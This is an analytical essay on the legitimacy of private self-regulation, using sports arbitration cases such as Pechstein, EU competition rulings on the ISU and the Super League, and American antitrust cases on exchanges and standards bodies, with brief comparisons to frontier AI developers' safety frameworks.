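# Conditional private self-regulation: good governance, fair process, public standards and court review, from sports bodies to AI developers

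## Why private rules and private tribunals need justifying

In private self-regulation, a body outside the state makes the rules for an activity, applies them and settles the resulting disputes. Sports federations, stock exchanges, press councils, technical standards bodies and the organisations that manage internet domain names all do this. A private regulator of this kind has no electorate and passes no statutes. Its power usually rests on contract, because anyone who wants to take part must first accept the rulebook. The rulebook often also requires disputes to go to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker gives a binding ruling in place of a judge.

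People have long asked whether the public should accept such power. One answer is that a private regulator may govern itself as long as it is well run and fair, meets standards that public authorities set, and stays open to court review. Scholars and judges have developed this answer most fully for international sport, where private rules apply across borders and can end a career.

### An athlete and her federation

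Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, took the anti-doping tests required of every competitor at the world championships in Hamar, Norway, in February 2009. The European Court of Human Rights recounts what followed in *Case of Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's world governing body, reviewed her blood profile and filed a complaint against her with its own Disciplinary Commission, which banned her for two years. She appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. Its panel heard the case in private, although she had asked for a public hearing, and upheld the ban that November. The Swiss Federal Court, the state court that hears challenges to CAS awards, rejected her challenge in February 2010.

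So the ISU wrote the rules, brought the charge and supplied the first judges. The CAS was more removed from the ISU, but it is a private-law foundation and not part of the Swiss state, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A on the judgment Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018) explains. Pechstein complained that federations appointed most members of the council that drew up the CAS's closed list of arbitrators. The Swiss Government replied that the council had a balanced membership, but acknowledged that the Olympic movement paid about 60 per cent of its budget.

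She had signed a statement accepting the ISU's regulations, its Disciplinary Commission and the CAS, so on paper she had consented. Such consent normally gives arbitration its authority. The parties give up a serious right, a hearing with all the safeguards of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights accepts the waiver only if it is free, lawful and unequivocal.

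The Swiss Government argued that the skater Claudia Pechstein had accepted arbitration freely. It said she could have contested the clause in a national court or used her renown to resist it, and that if unequal bargaining power were enough to invalidate an arbitration clause, all of contract law would be in doubt. The Strasbourg court contrasted her case with an earlier one, in which a group of civil engineering companies had accepted arbitration as a term of a contract with CERN, the European physics laboratory. A company like that can refuse, lose one contract and stay in business. Pechstein could refuse only by giving up her living as a professional skater, so the court classed her arbitration as compulsory, although no statute imposed it. She also had no rival federation to join. In a later round of her litigation, a Munich appeal court called international federations monopolists, according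 to Doping.nl's *Oberlandesgericht München Teil-Urteil AZ. U 1110/14 Claudia Pechstein vs DESG & ISU*. German lawyers call the rule of one federation per sport the *Ein-Platz-Prinzip*.

The court found that arbitration was not compulsory for Adrian Mutu, the Romanian footballer whose case it decided together with hers. Chelsea had dismissed him after he tested positive for cocaine, and a FIFA chamber ordered him to pay the club about 17 million euros. He too argued that players have no real bargaining power. But FIFA's regulations left players free to sue in the ordinary courts, and he could not show that other clubs would have refused to hire him without an arbitration clause. Arbitration is therefore compulsory when people cannot practise their profession without accepting it, and a weak bargaining position alone is not enough.

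The judges left compulsory arbitration in place but held that a tribunal people cannot avoid must offer them the full safeguards of Article 6. Fair procedure has to make up for the lack of real consent.

### What speaks for self-government, and what against

Federations' first argument for regulating themselves is that they know their sport. Parrish (2016), in *The Autonomy of Sport*, cites the European Court of Justice's remark that national federations "normally have the necessary knowledge and experience" to run their own affairs. The argument is strong for some decisions and weak for others, as two CAS cases in Foster (2005), in *Lex Sportiva and Lex Ludica*, show. At the 1996 Olympics, a boxer disqualified for a low blow asked the arbitrators to overturn the referee's decision. They declined because the referee in the ring was better placed to judge, a reason that is hard to dispute.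 In the other case, the world swimming federation punished violence at a junior water polo tournament by excluding Italy from the next junior championships as well. The ban fell on a new set of players, while those who had fought could go on to compete as seniors. The arbitrators again deferred to the federation, this time on what was "fair and appropriate", although knowing water polo does not make a federation a better judge of collective punishment.

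Parrish also notes that arbitration is quicker and cheaper than litigation, and that sport pays for it rather than the taxpayer. But a private tribunal saves time only if the losing side accepts it as a proper tribunal. Pechstein's appeal to the CAS took four months, while the dispute over whether the CAS was entitled to decide it took far longer. ISU (2025) announced a settlement in March 2025, after tests at a Swiss hospital had found that she had a mild form of an inherited blood condition.

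The best argument for private rule in sport is probably uniformity. Athletes from all over the world compete in many countries, under organisations based in several others. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a single specialised tribunal makes procedure more uniform and the law more certain. Pechstein herself relied on sport's international reach when she called recourse to national courts illusory, since a national judgment would bind in only one state and she competed in many.

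But governing bodies have a conflict of interest. As Parrish points out, they now sell as well as regulate, and the dual role invites abuse. A body that earns money from a competition has a financial interest in who may enter it and on what terms. Windholz and Hodge, in *International Sports Regulation*, describe contract terms that restrict athletes' freedom to change employer, to speak and to associate, and they observe that states have in effect delegated the protection of their citizens' rights to "quasi-commercial, non-government bodies". A federation's decisions can also damage the business of broadcasters, advertisers and retailers. They never joined the federation, so even a free agreement between it and its athletes could not justify those decisions to them.

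Compulsory arbitration worsens these worries because it removes the usual option of going to court. Foster warns that if people come to see the Court of Arbitration for Sport as just another part of the federations' private power, mandatory arbitration may look like a way to avoid proper legal process.

### Parrish's argument for conditional autonomy

According to Richard Parrish, a professor of sports law at Edge Hill University in England, sports federations use "autonomy" to mean the freedom, without undue outside influence, to write and interpret sporting rules, choose leaders and styles of governance, and obtain public money without disproportionate conditions. Defenders of that freedom tend to see every judgment against a federation as a loss. When the European Court of Justice examined in *Meca-Medina* (2006) whether anti-doping rules were proportionate, Gianni Infantino, later the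 president of FIFA, objected that this method invited litigation and moved decisions from qualified sports bodies to judges. Critics of autonomy see each exemption for sport as a defeat for the law.

Parrish rejects the zero-sum view that both sides share. His argument is brief but not hard to extend. A federation that runs a fair tribunal gives judges less reason to intervene, so a better process can both protect athletes more and give the federation more freedom in practice. Two years later, the Strasbourg judges took much the same view when they accepted that a private tribunal, followed by a limited appeal to a state court, could be an appropriate solution for sport.

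Parrish then proposes treating autonomy as a partnership between the sports movement and public authorities. The partners would bring governance and dispute resolution in sport into line with universally recognised standards, adjusted for what is specific to sport. He concludes that autonomy is "not an absolute principle" and depends on whether sports bodies keep to principles of good governance and fair dispute resolution. This is the principle of conditional autonomy. He warns that if federations do not adapt, people with grievances will go to the ordinary courts, or public authorities will feel justified in regulating sport from outside.

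Unlike the other claims, the warning gives federations a prudential reason to reform, which a federation could ignore if courts and ministers seemed unlikely to intervene. The claim that autonomy *ought* to be conditional needs a justification that does not depend on the strength of the threat. The reasoning on compulsory arbitration provides one, since someone who cannot leave has a claim to fair treatment whether or not anyone will enforce it. Parrish also leaves open who decides that a federation has met the conditions and what happens if it stops meeting them. If federations themselves define the specific nature of sport, the allowance for it could excuse them from many of the conditions.

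### Between private rule and state rule

Scholars of business regulation had worked on the same problem for decades. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, describes arrangements ranging from private ordering without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. Under pure self-regulation, an industry writes and polices its own rules without state involvement. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, use "co-regulation" to mean self-regulation by an industry association with some government oversight or ratification. One of their examples is an Australian code for supermarket checkout systems, which the retailers' association negotiated with the Trade Practices Commission and consumer groups. Shoppers enforced the code by claiming a product free if the checkout charged the wrong price for it.

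Enforced self-regulation applies to single firms and gives the state a more coercive role. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) originally proposed that the government compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. The company then sets up an independent inspection group, and government inspectors audit that group's independence and toughness. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability. Breaches of the rules are punishable by law once the agency has ratified them.

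The case for leaving so much to the company is that private bodies have more capacity to inspect than government does. Braithwaite reports that the American securities dealers' association inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while the federal regulator inspected 5.5 per cent of non-member dealers in 1969. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. These figures measure effort, not results, and the drug companies involved were among the more reputable. Braithwaite also argued that companies may be more capable than government of regulating themselves without being more willing to do it, and he expected voluntary schemes to fail where compliance costs companies substantial money over the long run.

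Parrish's partnership is closest to co-regulation, except that the state did not delegate the powers involved. Ayres and Braithwaite treat self-regulation as subcontracting, in which the state hands part of its task to firms and can take it back. They argue that such delegation should be "neither wholesale nor unconditional", and they expect softer methods to work best when the regulator can credibly threaten tougher ones. Sports federations built up their powers by contract, and public authorities attached conditions later. A government that withdraws its approval from a federation therefore gains no power to run world speed skating. Conditions on this kind of private regulator are only as effective as the means of enforcing them. In Pechstein's case, the Swiss Government even suggested that the CAS might move its seat to a country outside the Council of Europe, beyond the reach of the Strasbourg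 court.

### Legitimacy and a four-part test

A regulator is legitimate when people have good reason to obey it or defer to it, not merely when they do so. Pechstein's signature served her federation's purposes, but it is poor evidence that the federation's power was legitimate, so that power needs a justification other than consent.

Private rules and tribunals might be justified by participation, procedure or results, which political scientists call input, throughput and output legitimacy. Rules have a better claim on people who had a say in making them, and the Swiss Government relied on this argument when it said that athletes could influence their federations' regulations. Even if they could, that would not justify the rules to outsiders. Procedure matters because someone who loses after a proper hearing before an independent panel that gives reasons has less to complain about than someone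 convicted by the prosecutor's colleagues. The arguments from expertise, speed and uniformity are about results. They justify having a system of private rules more readily than they justify what it does to one person, as the example of the young Italian water polo players suggests.

None of them removes the need for some public footing. A tribunal, the European Court of Human Rights insists, must be "established by law", because a body set up without regard to the will of the legislature would lack the legitimacy to judge individuals in a democratic society. Putting this together with Parrish's two conditions gives a test in four parts:

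1. *Accountable rule-making.* The people whom the rules bind or harm have a real say in them, and the private regulator has to answer to someone for what it writes.
2. *A fair tribunal.* A person in dispute with the regulator gets notice, a hearing, an independent decision-maker, equal treatment, reasons and a route of appeal.
3. *A public standard with supervision.* A public authority sets requirements that the regulator must satisfy, checks that it does, and can withdraw its recognition if it does not.
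4. *Court review.* An ordinary court can review a private rule or decision, refuse to enforce it or set it aside.

The first two parts of the test, good governance and fair dispute resolution, come from Parrish. The other two, public standards and court review, fill a gap he left by having someone other than the private regulator judge whether it meets its conditions. How strictly the test applies should depend on how easily people can leave the regulator. Traders who can move to another exchange need less protection from their current exchange's rules than a skater needs from the only federation in her sport.

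The safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, raise the same question. In its framework, each developer states what dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards or limits follow. The developer writes the rule, tests its own model and decides what the result means, and it has a product to sell. It is also likely to know its systems better than an outside inspector would, so Braithwaite's gap between being capable and being willing applies here too. Unlike a federation's rulebook, which binds other people, a safety framework binds at most the company that wrote it. Those who would suffer if the safeguards failed have signed nothing, so their position is closer to that of the broadcasters and retailers outside sport than to that of Pechstein, who signed under pressure. They usually do not have even a private tribunal to complain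 to.

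## Who makes the rules: governance conditions on private regulators

Accountable rule-making, the first part of the test, depends largely on who belongs to the body that writes the rules. The members of the International Skating Union are national skating associations, so neither a skater nor a company that wants to stage its own races has a vote. A regulator can still consult people without a vote before it adopts a rule and hear them before it applies one. Accountability also depends on how the regulator treats members who stand to gain from a rule, for instance whether it lets them vote on it. The regulator should publish each rule before it takes effect, give reasons for it, and make it go no further than its purpose requires.

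Codes of good governance for sports federations cover most of this, and *Between Autonomy and EU Law* (Kamenecka-Usova, Donāne and Greine, 2026) describes good governance as a key mechanism for reconciling the autonomy of sport with accountability. But outsiders cannot enforce a voluntary code. The conditions with legal force have come largely from competition law, which legislators wrote for cartels and monopolies. The EU treaties do not directly address how a federation should govern itself, so the EU's judges and the European Commission had to develop a concept of legitimate sports governance case by case. As a result, according to the paper, EU law allows sport conditional autonomy and does not try to replace sport's internal law.

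### The Meca-Medina test

EU law constrains private regulators mainly through two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 prohibits agreements between businesses, and decisions by associations of businesses, that restrict competition. Article 102 prohibits a dominant business from abusing its position. Any body that carries on an economic activity counts as a business, whatever its legal form. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in *European Superleague Company* (2023) that both articles apply to FIFA and UEFA, the governing bodies of world and European football, because they organise and market tournaments and exploit the rights to them. (This court is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg that heard Pechstein's case.) The articles do not apply to a few rules that federations adopt on purely non-economic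 grounds, such as the rule that keeps foreign players out of national teams. The judges have kept that exception narrow.

*Meca-Medina* (2006), the anti-doping case that Gianni Infantino disliked, supplied the general test for everything else. Two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for nandrolone, a steroid, challenged the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules as a restriction of competition. Under the test, which the court had first developed for a professional association, a rule that restricts competition falls outside Article 101 if the association shows that:

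1. the rule pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest, one that is not itself anticompetitive;
2. the means it uses are genuinely necessary for that objective;
3. the restriction that inevitably comes with those means goes no further than necessary, and in particular does not eliminate all competition.

The dispute was about the nandrolone level above which the Olympic rules treated an athlete as doped. Such a threshold limits what athletes may do and can reduce competition between them. But it protects their health, their equality of opportunity and the fairness of the contest, and the judges held that it fell outside the prohibition.

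The test obliges a federation to give reasons, because it must state what a rule is for and then defend the connection between the rule and the aim. The world swimming federation would have struggled to do that for its ban on Italy's next junior water polo team, since it could have banned the players who had fought. (Whether a junior tournament is enough of an economic activity for competition law to apply at all is doubtful.)

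But the *Meca-Medina* test covers a rule's content and largely leaves out who wrote it. A closed committee that consulted nobody can still write a proportionate rule. In two judgments of 21 December 2023, the court came closer to addressing who holds the power and what interests they have.

### Regulators that license their own rivals

*International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned the commercial role of Pechstein's federation, which sells speed skating and figure skating events. The ISU's rules also required anyone else to get its authorisation before holding an international competition, and skaters who entered an unauthorised event faced severe penalties. Two professional skaters complained to the European Commission, which found in 2017 that the rules broke Article 101. It ordered the ISU to end the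 infringement but did not fine it. *European Superleague Company* arose from a similar arrangement in football. When a company planned a new competition between leading clubs, FIFA and UEFA announced that they would apply their prior approval rules. Clubs that joined risked exclusion from every FIFA and UEFA competition, and their players risked losing their places in national teams.

The reasoning in both cases starts from the conflict of interest. A body that stages competitions and also decides who else may stage them can refuse entry to a rival or favour its own events. The court did not require federations to give up either role. Football needs common rules and a common calendar if clubs are to compete on merit, so prior approval and the penalties that enforce it are legitimate in principle. But the court required a federation to limit its own discretion before using its power of approval.

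The federation's criteria for approval must be transparent, clear and precise, and must be accessible before the federation applies them. It may not set stricter requirements for an outsider's tournaments than for its own. It also may not set identical requirements that an outsider could not realistically meet, for example because they presuppose powers that only a federation has. The federation must set time limits for applying and for deciding, and these must not keep rivals out. Any penalty must reflect the nature, duration and seriousness of the breach, and the criteria must be precise enough for someone else to review how the federation used them.

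According to the Spanish court that referred the football case, FIFA and UEFA had no such framework. The ISU's rules likewise left it free to accept or refuse events as it saw fit. That was enough for a breach, because a dominant body with unlimited power to exclude rivals infringes the law even if it never misuses that power. This goes beyond *Meca-Medina*, because the fault lies in how the federation has organised its power, not in any single rule or refusal.

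The judges also rejected two arguments that private regulators often make. The first is that they need less supervision than a public monopoly because the state gave them no special rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that limits are "all the more necessary" when a dominant body has, through its own conduct, put itself in a position to exclude others. The second argument is that nobody has to deal with them. In theory anyone could found a football competition outside FIFA and UEFA, but their control over clubs and players made one unviable in practice. The theoretical alternative therefore carried little weight, as did Pechstein's freedom to stop skating for a living.

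Even so, the case did not concern the provisions of the federations' statutes on their organisation and functioning, and nothing in the judgment gives players, clubs or rival organisers a seat on a committee. Nor did the court rule on the merits of the Super League project. *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that the court also indicated how federations could justify prior approval in future. They can keep the power if they write good criteria and apply them evenly. Outsiders gain grounds to challenge a refusal, but no vote on the rules.

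### Weatherill's objection

Under EU competition law, a restriction "by object", such as price-fixing, is so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effect on the market. For a restriction "by effect", the authority or complainant must compare actual competition with what it would be without the rule. Under the 2023 judgments, approval powers without proper criteria are restrictions by object, and the *Meca-Medina* test does not apply to such restrictions.

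A federation in that position can rely only on the exemption in Article 101(3), which has four conditions. The rule must produce efficiency gains, give users a fair share of them, impose only restrictions that are indispensable to them, and leave some effective competition in place. The federation has to prove all four with convincing arguments and evidence, and benefits to its own business do not count as gains. The court called these conditions more stringent than those of *Meca-Medina*. They also suit sport badly, because a rule that keeps a league balanced or protects young athletes may be worth having and still produce no efficiency gain that a federation could demonstrate.

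In *Protecting the Conditional Autonomy of Governing Bodies in Sport From Review*, Stephen Weatherill (2024), a scholar of EU sports law, writes that for fifty years the court let sporting practices stand if they were necessary for legitimate objectives and proportionate. He calls this model admirable and fears that the change of 2023 endangers conditional autonomy because it will stop judges from even considering what is special about sport. When he wrote, cases were pending on football's transfer system, on players' agents and on where clubs may play. He urged the court to treat most governance choices as restrictions by effect. He still wants federations to be subject to review, but wants that review to consider the sporting context as well as the market.

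The objection has limited force in the two 2023 cases. Both federations lost because they had no adequate criteria, and a federation can fix that by writing some. The court also said that the nature and organisation of a sport may affect whether a rule restricts competition by object, so federations can still make sporting arguments at that earlier stage. The objection is harder to answer for rules that restrict competition directly, however carefully a federation has drafted them. In *Diarra* (2024), the court held that some of FIFA's rules on players who break their contracts had the object of restricting competition, much as Weatherill had feared. Kamenecka-Usova and colleagues, who take *Diarra* into account, describe the relation between EU law and sport's own rules as a structured coexistence but consider it legally fragile.

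The dispute is partly about what the conditions are for. If they are meant to make federations give good reasons, a test that excludes some of those reasons defeats the purpose. But a strict rule makes sense if the aim is to contain a conflict of interest, since a conflicted regulator can always find a respectable justification for excluding a rival. Weatherill's proposal seems right for rules that offer the federation little commercial gain, but less convincing for the power to license competitors.

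### The arbitration clause in the skating case

The ISU's regulations gave the Court of Arbitration for Sport exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about authorisation and penalties. The Commission thought this made the infringement worse, because it left athletes and organisers without effective court review under EU competition law. The General Court, the EU's lower court, disagreed. It held that sport's special nature could justify sending disputes to a specialised tribunal, and that anyone harmed could still claim damages in a national court or complain to a competition authority.

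On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the Commission. People may submit disputes to arbitrators whose awards courts review only lightly, but that review must cover compliance with Articles 101 and 102, which are part of EU public policy, the rules that EU law treats as fundamental. The reviewing court must also be able to refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. The Swiss Federal Court, which reviews CAS awards, cannot do so because Switzerland is outside the EU. The Court of Justice considered the requirement especially important where one party imposes arbitration on the other. Claims for damages and complaints to authorities can supplement such review but cannot replace it.

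This obligation completes the list of governance conditions, since published criteria restrain a federation only if someone independent can enforce them. It applies wherever a federation implements its rules in EU territory, so a federation cannot avoid it by basing itself or its tribunal elsewhere. Antoine Duval, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, called this part of the ruling one of the least visible and potentially most consequential findings of that day. The court built on it in its later *Seraing* ruling, which belongs to the wider law on reviewing private decisions.

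### Notice and reasons on the stock exchange

American judges had dealt with the procedures of powerful private bodies sixty years earlier. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, was not a member of the New York Stock Exchange, but one of his two firms relied on private telephone lines to the trading desks of ten member firms. The market it traded in had no central floor, so a dealer needed such lines to get quotations quickly. The Exchange temporarily approved the lines in 1958, but in February 1959 it withdrew its approval without warning and ordered its members to disconnect them. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, and each time officials told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. By his account, one of his firms soon ceased to operate and the other shrank badly.

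The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) depended on how two statutes related to each other. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits businesses from jointly boycotting another business, and the disconnection was a boycott of that kind. The members had promised in advance to obey the Exchange, but a general promise to join in future restraints does not excuse them. However, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to regulate their members, including how members dealt with outsiders. The Exchange argued in effect that this duty protected it from antitrust law.

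The justices held that the 1934 Act exempted a restraint from antitrust law only as far as the restraint was necessary to make the Act work. The federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, could alter an exchange's rules but could not review how an exchange applied them to a particular person, so without antitrust law nobody would have checked the decision against Silver. No aim of the Act required the Exchange to act in secret. A regulator that must state its charge is less likely to make one it cannot support, and the accused may be able to clear up a mistake. A court can also review a reasoned decision far more easily. The Exchange objected that disclosure would expose its informants to defamation suits. The justices answered that defamation law already gave such communications some protection, and that the Exchange could hold the hearing in private.

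Until *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), lawyers could read *Silver* as imposing a general duty of fair procedure on private associations. In the 1985 case, a purchasing cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member without notice or a hearing, and an appeal court had condemned the expulsion for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed. It explained that procedure mattered in *Silver* because the Exchange needed the 1934 Act to excuse conduct that was otherwise illegal. If an expulsion does not harm competition, the lack of a hearing does not make it an antitrust violation. The expelled retailer would first have to show, for example, that the cooperative had market power or controlled access to something its rivals needed to compete.

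The narrower rule leaves many people without a remedy, but its central idea is sound. Losing his connection to the market harmed Silver more than exclusion harms a retailer who can buy stationery elsewhere. American law has thus independently reached a principle like the one in Pechstein's case, that a regulator must meet stricter procedural requirements the more power it has over those who depend on it.

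### A packed meeting

The next American case concerned an association that followed its procedures exactly. The National Fire Protection Association is a private body whose members come from industry, labour, universities, insurers, medicine, the fire services and government. It had more than 31,500 members at the time of the case. It publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law with little or no change. Insurers, testing laboratories and electrical inspectors also rely on the Code, so a product it leaves out is hard to sell.

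In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association's National Electrical Code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. A manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed adding its product, and one of the association's professional panels approved the proposal. It then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel companies and their agents recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold nothing electrical and the wife of a sales director. The industry paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses for the recruits. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals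 to tell them where to sit and when to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical papers needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits came and voted as instructed, about 70 per cent of the other members voted for it (390 to 164). It would have passed if just five recruits had stayed at home. The plastic manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which refused to intervene because, in its view, the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

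The process had almost every formal element of good rule-making: membership was broad and open, experts examined the proposal, a majority decided in a meeting, and the loser could appeal. Its weakness was its openness, since anyone could join and vote and no rule kept one interest from buying a majority. Limiting the share of votes any industry could cast, or making new members wait before voting, would probably have stopped the plan.

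The steel companies also had a scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires, and the jury accepted that Allied acted at least partly from a genuine belief that it was unsafe. The jury still found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples. A sincere view about safety does not excuse the method, since the steel group could have presented its evidence at the meeting. The association later approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 Code and for all buildings in 1987.

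Allied's main defence was that it had, in effect, been lobbying. American antitrust law lets companies jointly petition the government, even for laws that hurt their rivals. Allied compared a vote on the Code to a vote in a legislature because so many governments copied the Code into law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison because no government had given the association official authority and some of its decision-makers stood to profit from the result. The Court noted that agreeing on a product standard means agreeing not to make or buy certain products. Safety standards agreed among competing AI developers could have the same effect. Private standards can still benefit competition if they rest on expert judgment and the procedure prevents members with a stake in the outcome from biasing them. An association cannot make its members' conduct lawful by adopting rules without such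 safeguards.

Congress later gave standards bodies an incentive to adopt procedural safeguards. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a body that notifies the federal antitrust authorities of its work can limit its exposure to actual damages instead of triple damages, and courts must weigh the benefits of its standard-setting against the harm. To qualify, its process must provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeal and consensus. The 1980 meeting was open and allowed an appeal, but it plainly lacked balance. The Act protects the organisation but not participating companies, so a company in Allied's position would still face triple damages.

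### Governance on paper

Critics of governance codes object that private regulators can comply formally without changing who holds power. The electrical code vote supports this objection, since an assessor who checked the association against a typical governance code that year would have found that it met most of the requirements. Indices of sports governance have the same weakness. The Sports Governance Observer, run by the Danish organisation Play the Game, scores federations on safeguards such as published accounts, term limits and conflict-of-interest rules. A score can show that a safeguard exists, but a federation's leaders may have learned to work around it.

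Competition law does better on this point because judges look at how a rule operates. A federation could require the same financial guarantee from every organiser, but under the 2023 judgments that requirement would still fail if only the federation could afford it. The jury in the conduit case likewise looked beyond the association's rulebook to what happened in the hall. This scrutiny is slow and expensive, and it depends on someone with the money and motive to sue. The Supreme Court ruled on the conduit case in 1988, eight years after the vote. Paper requirements such as published criteria and written reasons are useful because a court can later check the decision against them.

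Competition law also does little for people endangered by a lax private rule, though it helps those whom a private rule shuts out of a market. If the plastic manufacturers had packed the meeting instead, and the fumes had proved deadly, the steel companies would have faced more competition, which is not an antitrust injury, and the people living in the high-rises would have had no antitrust claim.

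## What makes a private tribunal fair

The second part of the test concerns what happens when someone disputes a private regulator's decision. A tribunal can treat that person unfairly at any stage, from the clause that sends the dispute to arbitration to the publication of the award. Claudia Pechstein's case went through every stage at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), and courts in Switzerland, Strasbourg and Germany then spent years considering how she should have been treated.

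### The clause

Mamane and Boehm (2015), in *The most recent decision in the Pechstein saga*, report that the arbitration clause was in the registration form for the 2009 world championships. Athletes don't negotiate these forms, and the Swiss Federal Court had acknowledged in an earlier case that professionals have no choice but to accept such clauses.

Because Pechstein's arbitration was compulsory, the CAS had to give her every guarantee of Article 6. When both sides choose arbitration freely, the European Court of Human Rights applies independence and impartiality more flexibly, because the parties normally appoint some of the arbitrators. The footballer Adrian Mutu could have gone to an ordinary court, but he also kept the full guarantees because he had objected to one of the arbitrators during the proceedings and so had not unequivocally given up his right to an impartial tribunal.

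The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaint challenging admissibility of arbitration clause successful* (2022) summarises the best argument for why a private foundation in Lausanne should owe a skater what a state court would owe her. A state that recognises arbitration turns claimants away from its own courts and enforces the arbitrators' award. It may do so only if the procedure offers effective legal protection and meets the minimum standards of the rule of law. Where one party can dictate the contract, the law must also protect the other party's ability to decide for herself. A federation can keep a skater from competing without a court's help, but it needs courts to refuse to hear her claim, and they can set conditions for refusing.

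The Article 6 guarantees need not apply at every level. O'Leary (2021) explains in *Independence and impartiality of sports disputes resolution in the UK* that a defective first hearing can satisfy Article 6 if a later body meets its requirements and can reconsider both the facts and the law. The Strasbourg judges therefore did not examine whether the International Skating Union's Disciplinary Commission should have sat in public. The Swiss Federal Court could not reopen the facts, so only the CAS could have given Pechstein a full and fair hearing.

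### Who chose the arbitrators

In 2009, the twenty-member International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS) ran the CAS. The international federations, the national Olympic committees and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) each appointed four members. Those twelve chose four more to safeguard athletes' interests, and the sixteen chose a final four who were supposed to be independent of the sports bodies.

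ICAS then drew up the list of almost 300 arbitrators. In principle, three fifths were people whom the same sports bodies had proposed, one fifth were chosen with athletes' interests in mind, and one fifth were independent. Pechstein and the ISU could each pick one arbitrator, but only from this list. The head of the CAS appeals division, who also sat on ICAS, appointed the third, who presided. Arbitrators served renewable four-year terms, and ICAS could remove them for failing in their duties, giving only "brief reasons".

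The European Court of Human Rights held, by five votes to two, that this arrangement did not violate Article 6. The majority accepted that sports bodies had real influence over appointments, but wanted evidence that the arbitrators on the list, or most of them, individually lacked independence. Pechstein had challenged only the presiding arbitrator, as biased against athletes accused of doping, and the judges found her allegations too vague. They also rejected her argument about funding, because states pay for the courts that hear claims against them. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state judge normally has secure tenure, whereas a CAS arbitrator who wanted another term depended on a council that sports bodies had largely appointed.

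Judges Helen Keller and Georgios Serghides dissented. They argued that, under the court's settled case law, a tribunal must appear independent as an institution, whatever the qualities of its members. The court, they said, would never accept an employment tribunal made up almost entirely of employers' representatives, even if the member hearing a particular case was impartial. The CAS's own rules reserved only one fifth of its list of arbitrators for independent people. The judges were also not persuaded that sport needs a closed list of specialists, because companies in pharmaceutical and aviation disputes choose their arbitrators freely. And they doubted that the CAS was "established by law", since the court had denied that status to a Czech arbitral tribunal whose list a limited company had drawn up.

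The dissent is more convincing. The majority asked for evidence of an arbitrator's private views, which athletes can seldom get, although they can find out who appointed the arbitrator. Evidence of private views does occasionally emerge, as in 2020, when the Swiss Federal Court annulled a CAS award against the swimmer Sun Yang because the presiding arbitrator had posted hostile remarks about Chinese people online. But most biased arbitrators don't reveal their views so openly, so a safeguard that depends on such evidence will miss most bias.

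Still, the majority had a point, because an interested body can appoint an independent person. The extent to which control over selection affects the result is partly an empirical question, which economists have studied in American securities disputes.

### What an informed choice is worth

Customers of American brokerage firms generally have to take disputes to arbitration run by FINRA, the industry's federally supervised self-regulator. For each case, a computer generates a random list of possible arbitrators, and each side strikes out some names and ranks the others. Because the list is random, any systematic difference between the arbitrators listed and those chosen must come from the selection process. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) compared arbitrators' records across roughly 9,000 cases and found that some consistently favoured the industry and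 others consumers. Those who favoured the industry were about 40 per cent more likely to be selected.

This is probably because firms arbitrate often and learn how arbitrators decide, while most customers arbitrate only once. To see how this knowledge helps, suppose a list has five arbitrators whose typical awards are $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and each side may strike two.

- The firm knows their records and strikes the two most generous, leaving 20, 30 and 40.
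- A customer who knows nothing strikes two of those three at random. Each is equally likely to remain, so the expected award is (20 + 30 + 40) / 3 = 30.
- A customer who knows the records strikes 20 and 30, which leaves 40.

The uninformed customer loses a quarter of the award, even though the list of arbitrators is neutral and both sides can strike the same number of names. Giving both parties the same formal rights is therefore not enough to make a tribunal fair if only one of them can use those rights.

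Selection also affects how arbitrators decide. They earn fees only when the parties select them, so if firms are better at selecting, arbitrators gain by leaning towards firms. Suppose all five in the example lower their awards by 5 to improve their chances. The informed customer now gets 35 and cannot recover the difference by researching the list. In a later version of the paper, the economists used a calibrated model to estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000. About 40 per cent of the gain would come from removing this tilt across the whole pool. In the model, giving the parties more choice helps informed customers and hurts uninformed ones.

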